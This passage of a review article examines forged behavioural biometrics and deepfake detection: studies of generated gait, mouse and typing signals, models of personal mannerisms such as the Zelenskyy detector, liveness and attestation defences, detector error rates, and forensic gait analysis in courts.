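| Tan and colleagues | Mouse | The same, plus type of recogniser and data from its users | 10 and 23 | 13–29% (equal error rate) | 59–92% |
| Eizaguirre-Peral and colleagues | Typing | Target's recordings and password | 1 target | Not measured | About 95% |
| Huang and colleagues | Air signature | Real users' recordings | 46 | 0.14% (SVM) | Almost none (network) |

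The rates are generally higher when the impostor has recordings of the target, but the signals and recognisers also differ, so the table cannot show how much the recordings contributed. In the mouse study, where the comparison is fairer, knowing the type of recogniser and having data from its users mattered more than the choice between imitation and simple statistics.

If an impostor has no recordings of the target, better training can teach the recogniser to reject strange inputs, as it did for gait. A good copy of the target's movements is harder to stop, because the recogniser cannot reject it without also rejecting the target. Tan and colleagues point out that a perfect imitation would pass exactly as often as the real person. A recogniser that accepts its user more reliably would therefore accept a perfect imitation more often too.

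An impostor with a recording might not need to generate anything, since the recording should pass about as often as the target does. Neither the mouse study nor the keystroke study measured how often recordings pass, so they do not show what generation adds. Generation should matter most when the system rejects exact repetitions or requires something the target has not been recorded doing, such as typing a new sentence.

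How realistic the theft is depends on the device. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an impostor could get gait data from a breached database, or from an app that people install for a discount. For headsets, Ibragimov and colleagues list those who could get movement data: the manufacturer, app developers, other users who film an avatar, and anyone with access to stored recordings. When recordings are public, it may be impossible to find out who used them.

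An attacker also has to get the false data into the system. Kumar and colleagues argue that forgery is pointless for someone who can already alter the authentication software on a phone, because that person could change the decision instead. This argument does not apply to the mouse study, in which the impostor controls the user's computer but a server makes the decision. Online services that rely on data from their customers' devices are therefore more exposed to generated signals than a phone that checks its own sensors.

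The recordings in these experiments were also unusually well suited to forgery, because they came from the same dataset as the recogniser's training data and showed the target doing the same kind of task. A thief may have only an old recording, or one of a different activity, and the headset tests suggest that a forgery based on such a recording would be less convincing.

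## Studies of whether generated people keep a person's gestures and mannerisms

A deepfake video often combines a target, whose face appears, with a driver, who performed the movements. In a face swap, software puts the target's face onto existing footage of the driver. In reenactment, it animates a picture of the target with the driver's head movements and expressions. Either way, the video may show the target's face with the driver's way of nodding, frowning or moving their hands. Generated walks tend to keep the gait of whoever supplied the movement, and researchers have tested whether the same is true of faces and gestures.

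Psychological evidence suggests that facial movement differs from person to person. *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (Chapariniya, Odobez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2001 experiment by Hill and Johnston in which people recognised individuals from facial movement alone, shown on neutral animated heads. An investigator with authentic footage of the target can therefore model their mannerisms and check whether a new clip fits, which could expose a fake that has no visible flaws. This should work less well on a lip-sync fake, which changes only the mouth in real footage of the target, or on a video generated from the target's own recordings, because neither needs another person's movements to animate the target's face.

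### Comparing a face with its behaviour

*Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the face and the movements in a clip belonged to the same person. The system combines an ordinary face recogniser with a network that compares four-second stretches of expressions and head movements. The researchers trained the network on 5,994 people in much the same way as a gait recogniser, and it also worked on new people if the researchers had some reference footage of them.

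Each part searches the reference footage for the person most similar to the one in the clip. The system accepts the clip as real only if both parts pick the same person and the face is similar enough. On average across five face-swap datasets, it accepted 96.5% of real clips and caught 91.8% of fakes. It did worst on one dataset, catching only 71.7% of the fakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that many of these fakes had failed to transfer the target's face, so both the face and the behaviour were still the driver's. In successful swaps, the behaviour resembled the driver's much more than the target's, as expected.

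One dataset included face swaps between US politicians and people who impersonate them. The system caught 95.8% of these fakes, even though impersonators practise the politicians' mannerisms. However, the reference footage seems to have included the impersonators as themselves, so the system could match a fake to the impersonator behind it. An investigator would rarely have such footage when the impersonator is unknown.

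The system needed only a modest amount of reference footage. Average accuracy on the politicians was 65.4% with two reference clips, 92.2% with 30 and 97.7% with 2,000. But the footage had to come from a similar situation, because people behaved differently when chatting on a couch than when speaking at a podium.

### A model of President Zelenskyy

In March 2022, a deepfake appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine surrendering to Russia. In response, Boháček and Farid (2022), in *Protecting President Zelenskyy Against Deep Fakes*, built a model of his mannerisms alone. They extended a 2019 method by Shruti Agarwal, Hany Farid and colleagues that used only the face and head.

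Boháček and Farid collected 506 minutes of authentic video from public addresses, press briefings, armchair interviews and recordings in a bunker, and cut it into ten-second clips. In each frame, software measured 20 features of the face and head, such as how far the inner brows were raised, and 12 coordinates for the shoulders, elbows and wrists. The researchers then calculated how strongly each pair of features rose and fell together in each clip. Barack Obama, for example, tends to tilt his head up when he smiles and down when he frowns, so the two features are correlated. The 32 features form 32 × 31 / 2 pairs, so 496 numbers described each clip.

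A one-class support vector machine learned which combinations of these numbers were normal for Zelenskyy. It needs no fakes for training and rejects any clip that falls too far outside the normal range. The researchers tested it on clips of Zelenskyy, other real people, three lip-sync fakes they had commissioned, and the surrender video. The table shows the share of clips it classified correctly.

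| Features | Real Zelenskyy | Seven public figures | Other people | Lip-sync fakes | Surrender video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and head | 94.7% | 91.7% | 91.1% | 17.4% | 83.9% |
| Arms and shoulders | 95.0% | 77.4% | 95.7% | 12.1% | 33.3% |
| Combined | 97.1% | 100% | 100% | 94.9% | 100% |

The combined model did far better on lip-sync fakes than either of the two smaller models it combines. Of its 496 correlations, 240 link a facial feature to an arm or shoulder, and neither smaller model includes these. A lip-sync fake probably disturbs them because it changes the mouth but not the body. For Zelenskyy, the correlations between head rotation and arm position were among the most distinctive.

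The journal version, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms* (2022), added eight voice measurements. Using facial, gestural and vocal features together, the model rejected every fake and every other person while accepting 99.9% of real clips.

These scores are probably too optimistic. The 506 minutes produced almost 158,000 clips, so a new clip started about every 0.2 seconds, and the researchers split the clips randomly between training and testing. Nearly every test clip of Zelenskyy therefore had an almost identical neighbour in the training data. A model that accepted only clips very similar to its training footage could pass this test but reject Zelenskyy's next speech. The test also included only about three minutes of deepfakes. The real people stood in for drivers, but they were not trying to move like Zelenskyy.

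Boháček and Farid expected the combination of face and gestures to "prove reliable for at least a few years" because deepfake developers concentrated on faces and voices, and realistic hands would be hard to generate. In the journal version, they added that generators produced only one frame or a few at a time and so could not reproduce patterns lasting ten seconds. They kept the trained model private to slow down anyone wanting to test forgeries against it. They also said the method needs at least eight hours of footage, which limits it to people who appear on camera a lot.

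### What viewers notice

Human viewers may also notice when the movements are wrong. In *Study of detecting behavioral signatures within DeepFake videos*, Miao, Kang and colleagues (2022) kept Donald Trump's appearance and voice but changed the source of his head and facial movements. The movements came from Trump or another celebrity saying something else, or from an actor performing Trump's words. Software matched the lips to the same audio every time. The software also processed the version with the original movements, so that viewers would not prefer it just for its image quality.

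The 122 viewers rated the original movements as significantly more like Trump in all three comparisons. About 60% found the original more natural than the version driven by another celebrity, and about 70% preferred it to the version driven by an actor. Tom Cruise's movements were an exception, with no significant difference in resemblance to Trump.

In the second comparison, the "wrong" movements were Trump's own, so viewers must have been responding at least partly to gestures that did not fit the words. The third comparison is better evidence that viewers noticed a different personal style, because the actors performed the right words. But the software may also distort a face more when the movements come from a face of another shape. Miao and colleagues overstate the findings when they conclude that people can identify when someone else's behaviour has replaced a speaker's. The viewers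 saw each fake beside a version with the original movements and rated both, whereas someone who comes across a deepfake online sees only the fake.

The result means a forger needs movements that suit the new speech as well as the target, so copying the target's old movements is not enough.

### Newer fakes with a driver

Chapariniya and colleagues studied reenactment with a system that discards appearance and keeps only changes between frames. The system had to distinguish videos in which people animated their own face from videos in which somebody else animated it. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a system ranks a random genuine video above a random false one, which is 50% for guessing.

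On 35 people not in the training data, the AUC was 61.0% from a single frame, 87.7% from about 2.6 seconds of movement and 89.1% from clips twice as long. Reenactment therefore preserves a good deal of the driver's facial movement, as this defence requires. However, the three generators were older than today's diffusion models, and none of the drivers tried to imitate the target. Chapariniya and colleagues also cite Sahadewa and colleagues, who found that such systems can learn to recognise which collection a video came from instead of who is driving it.

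Detectors that compare a clip with reference footage of the person may also depend less on movement than their makers suppose. In *MOTIF*, Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026) retrained one detector on different parts of the usual description of a face, which covers shape, expression and head position. The average AUC was 90.6% with the full description, 90.4% with shape alone and 89.7% with everything except shape. Replacing each clip's sequence of measurements with its average lowered performance by only 0.9 to 1.6 points.

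This resembles the finding that a single pose can identify a walker. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the software estimated the face's shape separately in every frame, and Affatato and colleagues suspect that these estimates also captured some of the expression. Some defences for a named person do not use movement. *Guard Me If You Know Me* (2025), for example, compares fine facial detail in still images.

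Face swapping can also damage the driver's movements, though in theory it preserves them. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (Murphy, Cook and Cuve, 2026) describes a program trained on real videos to classify expressions as positive, neutral or negative. It correctly classified 59.6% of real test videos but only 51.1% of face swaps, and the share of negative expressions it recognised fell from 50% to 25%. The movements in a face swap may therefore match neither the target nor the driver very well. This should not help the fake pass as the target, but it could make the driver harder to trace.

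Murphy and colleagues also built a detector that uses no information about the person in the video, and it classified 66.0% of videos correctly. Agarwal and colleagues reached 93.2% on clips from the same Google dataset. They had reference footage of the actors and compared faces as well as behaviour, so the gap does not measure the value of mannerisms alone. The dataset dates from 2019, so neither result is strong evidence about current generators.

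Farid has since worked on a detector that needs no model of the person. In *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, Norman and Farid (2025) describe current face swaps as "nearly flawless" and say that person-specific models are unlikely to scale because each person needs a separate one. Their detector measures how much a face's apparent identity varies during a video. It does not examine mannerisms, so its results are not evidence for or against the 2022 forecast.

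### Fakes without a driver

Lip-sync fakes keep the target's real head movements and most of their real expressions, so Agarwal and colleagues expected to have trouble detecting them. Affatato and colleagues found that detection performance varies widely. The table gives the AUC of their final detector, which combines a description of the whole face with a separate analysis of the lips.

| Type of fake | FakeAVCeleb | DeepSpeak | KoDF |
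|---|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 90.8% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Reenactment | Not included | 88.0% | 89.7% |
| Lip-sync | 63.7% | 87.3% | 97.2% |

The highest and lowest lip-sync figures come from fakes made with the same generator, so the difference must be due to the recordings or the people. Heavy compression, like that used by video-sharing sites, reduced the DeepSpeak figures to 76.5% for reenactment and 71.5% for lip-sync.

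A model of mannerisms should have the most trouble with a generator that learns from the target and produces all the movement itself. The best test so far is *ExposeAnyone*, by Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik (2026), which used Cameo, a feature of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 that makes new videos of a particular person. The researchers first trained a diffusion model on 445 hours of video to generate facial expressions that fit given speech, then adapted it to one person at a time with authentic clips.

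The method tests a suspect clip by adding noise to its sequence of expressions and measuring how well the model can predict that noise with and without the adaptation to the person. If the adaptation improves the prediction, the expressions are typical of that person. Dividing one error by the other removes much of the effect of what the speaker is saying. The model gives each person a single fixed face shape, so its results are better evidence about movement than those of detectors that mix shape and expression.

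Shiohara and colleagues collected 12 real and 12 fake clips for each of three well-known people. The model's AUC was 100% for one person, 98.6% for another and 84.7% for the third, for whom it misranked 22 of the 144 pairs of real and fake clips. POI-Forensics, a 2023 detector that also uses reference footage, averaged 52.6% on the same clips, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

More than three years after Boháček and Farid's forecast, a newer method could therefore still use facial mannerisms to expose fakes from a leading generator. Nobody seems to have tested the Zelenskyy model on such videos. The newer method also adapts to a person in about 15 minutes from eight videos, which weakens Norman and Farid's objection about scale.

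The defence has the broadest support against fakes with a driver, where several teams have tested it on many people. It is unreliable against lip-sync fakes. The evidence is encouraging for videos generated from the target's own recordings, but it rests on three people and 36 fake clips. Sora 2 was also not trained to match a model of anyone's mannerisms, and a generator trained to do so might defeat the defence more often.

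### Generators that learn personal gestures

The forecast relied on gestures as well as faces, but its reasons for relying on gestures are weaker now because developers of avatars try to reproduce the personal patterns that Boháček and Farid expected generators to ignore. An early example, *Speech Gesture Generation from the Trimodal Context* (2020), describes a model, trained on online videos of people talking, that generates gestures from the words of a speech, its sound and the speaker's identity.

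*PersonaGesture* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) needs only one clip of a person who was not in the training data. It compresses the clip into a short summary of habits, such as when the speaker starts a gesture, how large it is and how long they hold it. A diffusion model uses this summary to generate movements for a new speech. The system then adjusts those movements to bring their averages and spread closer to those in the clip. The output covers whole stretches of speech, so the argument that generators work on only a few frames at a time does not apply.

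Zhang and colleagues describe a difficulty close to the one in Miao and colleagues' experiment. A single clip shows both how a person generally moves and the movements that went with particular words. A system that copies too much of the clip repeats old gestures at the wrong moments, and one that keeps only the average pose loses the timing.

It is unclear whether the generated gestures would pass as the person's own. Zhang and colleagues compared motion numerically and asked people which results they preferred. They also tested whether generated motion could be matched to the right speaker, but they used their own style encoder to do it. An independent recogniser might give different results, as some did in the silhouette and mouse experiments.

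*PersonaGest* (2026), a separate system with a similar name, was evaluated with a classifier that sorts gestures by type, such as pointing or beating time, but not by who makes them. The scores for generated motion were within 4% of those for real motion. This is good evidence that the gestures suit the speech, but a generic speaker's gestures could score as well.

None of these systems has been tested against a method like Boháček and Farid's, which checks how the arms move together with the face and head. A system that generates only body motion would need another program to generate the face, and the movements of the two might not match. A system that learned both from the same footage could avoid this problem. The defence requires eight hours of video, which a forger can download as easily as an investigator can if the target is a world leader.

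## Tests of detectors and liveness checks

A model of someone's mannerisms requires authentic footage of that person, but other defences need no record of how the person moves. Some test whether a living hand is holding the phone, some test whether the data comes from a genuine sensor or from someone with a secret key, and others check video for traces of a generator.

### At the sensor

*A-Live* (Gharib, Burns and Zizi, 2026) describes a liveness test that checks a phone's motion data for the small, involuntary movements a hand always makes while holding it. All three authors work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the test.

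A-Live treats accelerometer and gyroscope readings as a sum, X(t) = M(t) + N(t) + E(t), where M is deliberate movement, N is small involuntary muscle movement, and E is vibration and sensor noise. The three overlap in strength and frequency, so A-Live doesn't separate them. It calculates about 50 numbers from one second of readings to describe how irregular the signal is and how its energy is spread across frequencies up to 45 hertz. About 100 small decision trees then classify that second as human or not. In the published examples, the signal from a hand was more irregular than the signal from a phone on a table or on a motorised rig.

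For the software test, the researchers used device farms, services that let customers run automated scripts remotely on real phones and tablets. They ran 1,000 sessions on each of 61 Android models and 40 Apple models. A-Live wrongly accepted nine of the 61,000 Android sessions and none of the 40,000 Apple sessions.

These rates are very low, but a script can operate a phone without moving it. The test may therefore have measured little more than whether A-Live can tell a resting phone from one in a hand. The errors may also have been concentrated in particular phone models. If all nine came from one Android model, its error rate would be 0.9% instead of 0.015%.

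In a harder, mechanical test, the researchers mounted a phone on a rig with several electric motors and tried many patterns of movement. A-Live rejected all of them. They don't give the number of attempts, so the result is hard to interpret. At the usual 95% confidence, no acceptances in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true acceptance rate of almost 10%, while none in 3,000 would put the rate below about 0.1%.

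The rig's builders also knew how A-Live works, but they describe no attempt to adjust the rig in response to A-Live's decisions. They also did not test generated sensor readings, although their list of threats includes software that produces them. This omission is serious because some gait recognisers accepted even random numbers.

A-Live wrongly rejected 0.43% of 3,000 trials by real people on Android devices and 0.32% of 2,500 on Apple devices. Like other liveness tests, it would not stop a living impostor, such as the imitator whom Kumar and colleagues trained on a treadmill.

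### Between the sensor and the verifier

A liveness test at the sensor is no use against an injection attack. According to Biometric Update, Allgrove, of the testing firm Ingenium, warned that such attacks can happen at any point between the sensor and the comparison.

In sensor authentication, the device signs each batch of readings with a secret key kept in a protected chip. The verifier checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the readings on the way. Someone could still resend an old batch, so the verifier can also supply a fresh random number for the device to sign with the data.

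Attestation adds evidence about the software that handled the readings. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026), which presents a hardware design for small processors, describes an earlier system whose attestation covers both the program and the sensor's settings. *Cerisier* (2026) gives a method for proving mathematically what a verifier may conclude from attestation. In one example, a protected program reads the value 21 from a sensor and a second program turns it into 42. By checking the second program, the verifier can be sure that the 42 came from a sensor reading and was not made up.

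In the mouse experiments by Tan and colleagues, the impostor controlled the user's computer. If the mouse had signed its own movements, the server could have rejected any that didn't come from it. A signature added by ordinary software on the same computer would have offered much less protection, because the impostor might have been able to get false movements signed too.

Signing sensor data defends against injection attacks but not presentation attacks, because a valid signature does not prove who moved the sensor. When the treadmill imitator walked with a phone, the phone took real measurements of the walk and could have signed them correctly. A camera with a protected key would also sign its footage of a video playing on a screen.

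The verifier also has to trust whatever does the signing. *SensorGuard-RV* notes that the earlier designs keep software inside the trusted part of the system, where a fault could lead the device to sign false data. Its own design leaves the final decision to hardware, which releases the decrypted readings only if they pass a check. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) considers biometric sensors spread through public places, where the people being identified must rely on someone else's equipment. It proposes simple security hardware that limits what even the owner can make the sensor do, usually with certification by an independent body.

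None of this yields an error rate comparable to a false match rate. A proof covers only the design it describes, so a particular product still needs testing. The European specification *Biometric data injection attack detection* gives guidance on planning such tests but does not cover testing for presentation attacks.

### In the exchange

A login can establish who started a virtual-reality session, but not whether the movements ten minutes later come from the same person. MoSign, the system by Che and colleagues, is meant to check this by hiding a changing mark in the avatar's movements.

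The user and one chosen verifier share a secret key. The verifier first sends the user a fresh random number. For each ten-second period, the user's software combines the key, the random number and the time into a 63-bit code, then regenerates the avatar's movements with the code hidden in their style. The verifier computes the same code independently and compares it with the one it reads from the movements.

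MoSign uses a challenge and a response, but the user doesn't perform a requested gesture, and the verifier has no stored record of how the user moves. The movements may not even identify the user, since Che and colleagues combined MoSign with a separate anonymising tool that reduced the identification of 1,000 headset users from 88.4% to 3.4%. MoSign therefore shows that the sender has the key, and anyone who stole the key would pass.

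A single reading matches if at least 47 of the 63 bits agree. Without the key, each bit has an even chance of being right, so a reading has about a 0.006% chance of matching. The verifier also tries the codes for the periods just before and after, in case the two clocks differ, which can triple the chance of a false match. In 516,096 readings with the wrong key, 0.016% matched. The full system combines successive readings to make its decision.

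The full system accepted 99% of genuine streams that arrived unaltered and 92% of those that had gone through seven kinds of distortion in a row. It accepted only 78% when just a short part of the movement survived. Verification is harder when the verifier sees only a video of the avatar. In a test that estimated the avatar's movements from rendered video, the verifier recovered 81% of the bits, or about 51 of 63.

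The security tests assumed an impostor who knew everything about the system except the key.

| Attempt | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Recording replayed in a new session | 1 of 10,056 |
| Recording replayed in the same session, one period late | 256 of 256 |
| Recording replayed in the same session, two periods late | 0 of 256 |
| Movements generated with full knowledge of the reader | 0.05% |
| One altered sample | 0.024% |
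| Up to 64 altered samples, with the verifier's decisions known | 1.7% |

Replays in the same session work for up to 20 seconds because the protocol allows for differences between clocks. The last two rows show why a service would have to limit the number of attempts. Che and colleagues did not try to prevent live relaying of a genuine user's movements, which they consider outside the scope of any such protocol.

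The main drawback for users is delay. The software needs a complete period before it can produce any marked movement, so the avatar lags 9.8 seconds behind its owner, which would make conversation almost impossible. A shorter period cut the delay to two seconds with little loss of accuracy. The avatar also moves less naturally. Its planted feet slid in 14.2% of frames, compared with 6.6% in the original recordings, though most of the increase came from regenerating the movement rather than marking it. Che and colleagues worked entirely with existing recordings, so nobody has reported what the system is like to use.

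### In the recording

An investigator who has only a video file, with no sensor to examine or cryptographic key to check, must rely on the footage itself. One approach is to look for movements that a human body could not make.

*HumanScore* breaks this down into six measures: extra limbs, changing bone lengths, impossible joint angles, body parts that pass through each other, excessive speed, and jerky motion. Five of them use the formula

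score = 100 × (1 − 0.5 × frequency − 0.3 × severity − 0.2 × persistence).

Frequency is the share of frames with a fault, severity is how bad the faults are on a scale from 0 to 1, and persistence is the longest unbroken run of faulty frames as a share of the video. A clip with faults in 10% of its frames, a severity of 0.2 and a longest run of 5% would score 88.

The thirteen generators averaged between 74.8 and 92.6 over all six measures, and real internet videos averaged 96.2. The gap is small compared with the measuring software's errors. Real people's bones do not change length during a video, yet real videos scored only 92.0 for constant bone length, and six generators scored higher. Movements recorded directly in a laboratory averaged 99.77, but the researchers had tuned the measures on those recordings.

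*HumanScore* compares generators and does not give error rates for classifying single clips. Averages of 92.6 and 96.2 do not show how often a generated clip would score higher than a real one. Most of the generators date from 2025, and newer ones may have fewer faults.

*MotionPhys* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on movement. It tracks points in the picture from frame to frame and measures how sharply their paths bend, how quickly they change direction, and how abruptly they speed up or slow down. It summarises these measurements over stretches of 8, 12 and 24 frames, which gives 504 numbers per video, and a set of decision trees uses those numbers to classify the video.

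MotionPhys correctly classified 84.2% of real videos and 72.8% of generated ones in one collection. In a second test, the researchers trained it on a single generator, Open-Sora, and tested it on that and others. Its AUC averaged 84.8% with Open-Sora included, at 99.9%, and 84.1% without it. The lowest result was 60.2%, for Wan 2.1. A general video classifier not designed around physics averaged almost as much over the full set, so the evidence that measuring physical movement helps is not yet strong. The collections also cover videos of all kinds, and a detector might do better or worse on videos of people only.

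Two other detectors focus on people but rely heavily on traces in the image. *AvatarShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a large model that processes both video and text. The model receives the video and the small differences between each frame and another network's reconstruction of it. Without these differences, the AUC for one generator fell from 95.7% to 71.8%.

*Stop My Dancing! Understanding, Detecting and Attributing Motion-Aware Deepfake Videos* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents MoDA, a detector for whole-body fakes. The generators in the study animate a picture of the target with someone else's poses. As the figure moves, the generator has to invent background and parts of the body that the picture did not show, which leaves unusual fine detail around the edges of the body. MoDA amplifies the fine detail, compares it with the ordinary image and gives most weight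 to the regions that move.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,363 real videos and made 30,122 fakes with six generators, mostly of people dancing. They kept the people and movements used for training out of the test. When tested on generators it had trained on, the detector MoDA wrongly flagged 2.3% of real videos and missed 1.6% of fakes. It did almost as well on fakes of people giving talks, catching 96.3%.

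All three detectors did worse on generators absent from their training.

| Detector | Reported by | Measure | Generators in training | Generators absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionPhys | He and colleagues | AUC | 99.9% | 60.2–99.5% |
| AvatarShield | Xu and colleagues | AUC | 88.7–98.1% | 80.4–94.0% |
| MoDA | Liu and colleagues | Fakes caught | 98.4% | 81.9% |

The last figure comes from 200 clips made with two commercial generators. Liu and colleagues sometimes call it accuracy, but all 200 clips were fake, so it doesn't measure false alarms. They also trained MoDA on one generator at a time and tested it on two others. They write that it always caught at least 75% of the fakes, but their table includes a result of 68.2%.

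Further training on just three labelled clips raised the score from 81.9% to 95.1%. New generators may therefore be only a temporary problem for a detector that is kept up to date, though updating it requires clips that are known to be fake. On 1,200 clips from the internet, accuracy was 78.1%. Errors were concentrated in clips that were heavily compressed or in which the person appeared small or hardly moved, and much surveillance footage has all these features.

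MoDA was also the only one of the three whose main experiments included an attacker who knew how it worked. Its accuracy fell to between 39% and 57%, depending on the attack and on how much the attacker knew. Adding altered clips to the training data raised accuracy from 39.4% to 52.3% in the hardest test and from 55.4% to 70.3% in another. Earlier detectors did even worse under the same attacks, but MoDA's accuracy is still too low for an investigator to rely on if the forger may have had access to the detector.

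### A fake or the wrong person

A detector can correctly classify a video as genuine without establishing who is in it. If someone puts on the target's coat and walks past a surveillance camera, the recording is genuine, so even a perfect detector of generated video would pass it. The Southampton defence against copied clothing addressed this problem by changing how the recogniser compares people.

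A detector might also correctly classify movement as generated when there is no impostor. For example, MoSign regenerates the movements of an honest user, and privacy tools replace people in real footage.

MoDA can also estimate which generator produced a fake, and its accuracy in choosing among three generators averaged 91.5%. This could help an investigator trace the software, but it doesn't identify who used it or who supplied the movements. The motion-transfer experiments suggest that a gait recogniser might help to find the person who supplied the movements.

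### Why a rare fake is hard to find

The rarer fakes are, the more likely it is that a flagged clip is real. The detector built for the CTrGAN paper's own videos had an average accuracy of about 96%. If a detector were right 96% of the time on both real and fake clips, and one clip in 10,000 were fake, it would probably catch the fake but would also flag 4% of the 9,999 real clips, or about 400. The chance that a flagged clip was fake would be 0.96 / (0.96 + 399.96), or about 0.24%.

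Running a second detector on the flagged clips would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it were also 96% accurate, it would cut the 400 false alarms to 16, and about one in 18 of the clips still flagged would be fake. In practice, the two detectors' errors probably overlap, because blur or compression that misleads one may well mislead the other.

The same detector is far more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fake by 0.96 / 0.04, or 24. If other evidence makes a clip as likely to be fake as real, an alarm raises the probability that it is fake from 50% to 96%. A court therefore cannot determine from an accuracy figure alone how likely a particular recording is to be fake.

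Real detectors can do better or worse than the example. At MoDA's false alarm rate of 2.3% on familiar material, 10,000 clips would produce about 230 false alarms. At MotionPhys's 15.8%, they would produce about 1,580. Liu and colleagues recommend using MoDA to decide which clips people should review first, not to remove videos automatically.

### People who move differently

Even a low error rate becomes noticeable if a system checks often. If each of A-Live's Android trials was a single one-second check and the errors were independent, continuous checking would reject a real person at least once in 23% of minutes. A service could avoid most of these rejections by combining several checks.

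The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because some people will be harder for A-Live to recognise as human than others. Gharib and colleagues do not state how many people took part, how old they were or whether any had a condition that affects movement. The 13 Android rejections could have been spread across 13 people or all have involved the same person. Parkinson's disease and essential tremor alter the small movements that A-Live measures. Someone who cannot hold a phone and uses it on a wheelchair mount may produce hardly any hand movement for the sensors to record.

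Detectors that look for unnatural motion could also flag real people who move unusually. *HumanScore* acknowledges that people with extreme flexibility can exceed its joint limits, which come from published studies of human movement. The researchers adjusted the tolerances using laboratory recordings of 17 people, too few to represent the range of human bodies. A sudden spasm could also exceed the limits on acceleration. MotionPhys, too, uses abrupt changes of movement as evidence that a video is fake. Its false alarm rate of 15.8% is an average over all real videos, with no breakdown by the age or health of the people shown. MoDA's results have no such breakdown either, though its false alarms came partly from motion blur, which has no obvious connection with disability.

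Defences that rely on keys should be fairer in this respect. An injury that changes someone's walk doesn't change the key in their phone, so signed data would still pass if the phone has the necessary hardware. MoSign doesn't compare users with their earlier movements either. However, it redraws every movement with a network trained on other people's recordings, which might make an unusual way of moving look more ordinary.

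## Evidence from deployed systems, investigations and courts

Police forces and banks use movement to identify people, but they publish little about how well this works. Courts are a better source of evidence because judges must give reasons for accepting or rejecting testimony about a suspect's walk.

### Police, borders and banks

The best-known police deployment is in China. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that police in Beijing and Shanghai were using gait recognition software from Watrix. The company's chief executive said it could identify people from up to 50 metres away with 94% accuracy. That figure is the vendor's own claim, and newer networks rank the right person first in only about 80% of searches on public outdoor datasets.

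In a more recent case, according to The Hitavada's *Walking style analysis helps cops nab attacker* (2026), police in the Indian city of Nagpur analysed a man's walk in footage from more than 80 cameras and identified him as a suspect in an attack on an 82-year-old woman. They also used AI tools and what the newspaper calls technical data, so it is hard to tell how much the walk contributed, and the arrest does not prove that they found the right man.

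Gait recognition at borders is still mostly a research subject. The EU-funded PopEye project is developing it to check travellers as they walk through a crossing.

Banks have used behavioural checks for years. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that the Royal Bank of Scotland was using software from BioCatch to monitor how customers typed, swiped and moved the mouse. In one case, someone logged into a wealthy customer's account, used the mouse's scroll wheel and typed numbers with the keys along the top of the keyboard. The customer did neither, and the bank stopped any money from leaving the account.

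This is good evidence that such checks can catch a thief, but the thief apparently did not try to behave like the customer. Vendors' figures for prevented fraud have the same limitation, because they do not show how many thieves tried to imitate anyone.

### Why the lack of known forgeries proves little

There seems to be no public record of generated gait, or any other generated movement, defeating a system in use. This is weak evidence that the systems are safe. A system that is fooled treats the forgery as a genuine user, so the operator may never notice it. If a bank's customer later complains, the bank may attribute the loss to a stolen password, and it has little reason to publish the details. If only 5% of successful forgeries were detected and made public, the chance of no public case after 13 successes would still be 0.95^13, or about 51%.

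There may also be no recorded cases because hardly anyone has tried. Few doors or accounts can be unlocked by gait alone, and a criminal who can persuade a customer to transfer money doesn't need to fake the customer's typing.

### How analysts compare two walks

In criminal cases, a person rather than software usually compares the gaits. Van Mastrigt, Celie and colleagues (2018) surveyed practice in the Netherlands, Britain and Denmark for *Critical review of the use and scientific basis of forensic gait analysis*, and estimated that the three countries had at most 30 gait analysts in total. Four analysts responded, and the busiest of them, Ivan Birch in Britain, handled about 30 cases a year.

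An analyst first checks whether the footage is good enough to use. A low frame rate can hide the moment a heel lands, and two cameras at different angles can make the same walk look different. The analyst then goes through a checklist of visible features, such as how far the feet turn out, whether the knees knock together and how the arms swing. In Britain and the Netherlands, two analysts independently score the footage of the unknown person and then the footage of the suspect. This order matters because an analyst who has already seen the suspect may look for the suspect's habits in a blurred figure.

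British analysts have used a more detailed checklist, the Sheffield Features of Gait Tool, since 2019. An analyst who uses it, Nadia Asgeirsdottir, described it at a murder trial in Northern Ireland, and the judge summarised her testimony when ruling on whether the jury should hear it (Scoffield (2022), in *The Queen v Raymond O'Neill*). For each feature, the analyst records whether it is marked or slight, whether it appears on some steps or most, and whether it affects only one side. Analysts generally want footage of six full steps. They do not add up a score or give any feature extra weight, so the conclusion depends on their judgement.

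The procedure does not remove the risk of bias. Van Mastrigt and colleagues note that analysts usually receive a few clips of the perpetrator and the suspect, which show much more than gait. An analyst who sees the same coat in both may find the match hard to ignore. Analysts also usually get no line-up of similar walkers in which they could pick the wrong person. Birch withdrew from the Northern Irish case because of the risk of bias. He had written a report on the footage in 2015, and when methods improved he advised the prosecution to have the footage analysed again by someone who had not seen it.

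Software has played a small part. In a method from Mark Nixon's group at Southampton, a person marks ten joints in every frame, and a program calculates the average distance between two sets of positions. Nixon handled at most five cases a year. As of 2018, van Mastrigt and colleagues knew of no criminal case that had used a fully automatic method.

### How well the comparison works

A feature is useful for telling people apart if it varies less within one person than between people. In laboratory studies, joint angles vary by about 1° to 3° between one person's walks at constant speed, and typically by 2° to 8° between people. That difference could help identify people, but even laboratory equipment measures most of these angles only to within about 5°, and an ordinary surveillance camera is probably far less accurate. Van Mastrigt and colleagues conclude that comparing joint angles measured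 from such footage is not meaningful with current techniques.

Differences in walking speed make the comparison harder. People bend their hips and knees more when they walk faster, and a perpetrator may hurry away from a crime scene while the suspect walks slowly across a police yard. One study found that joint angles changed least with speed when the leg was carrying the body's weight and when it was halfway through its swing. Analysts can choose frames from those two moments, if the camera recorded them.

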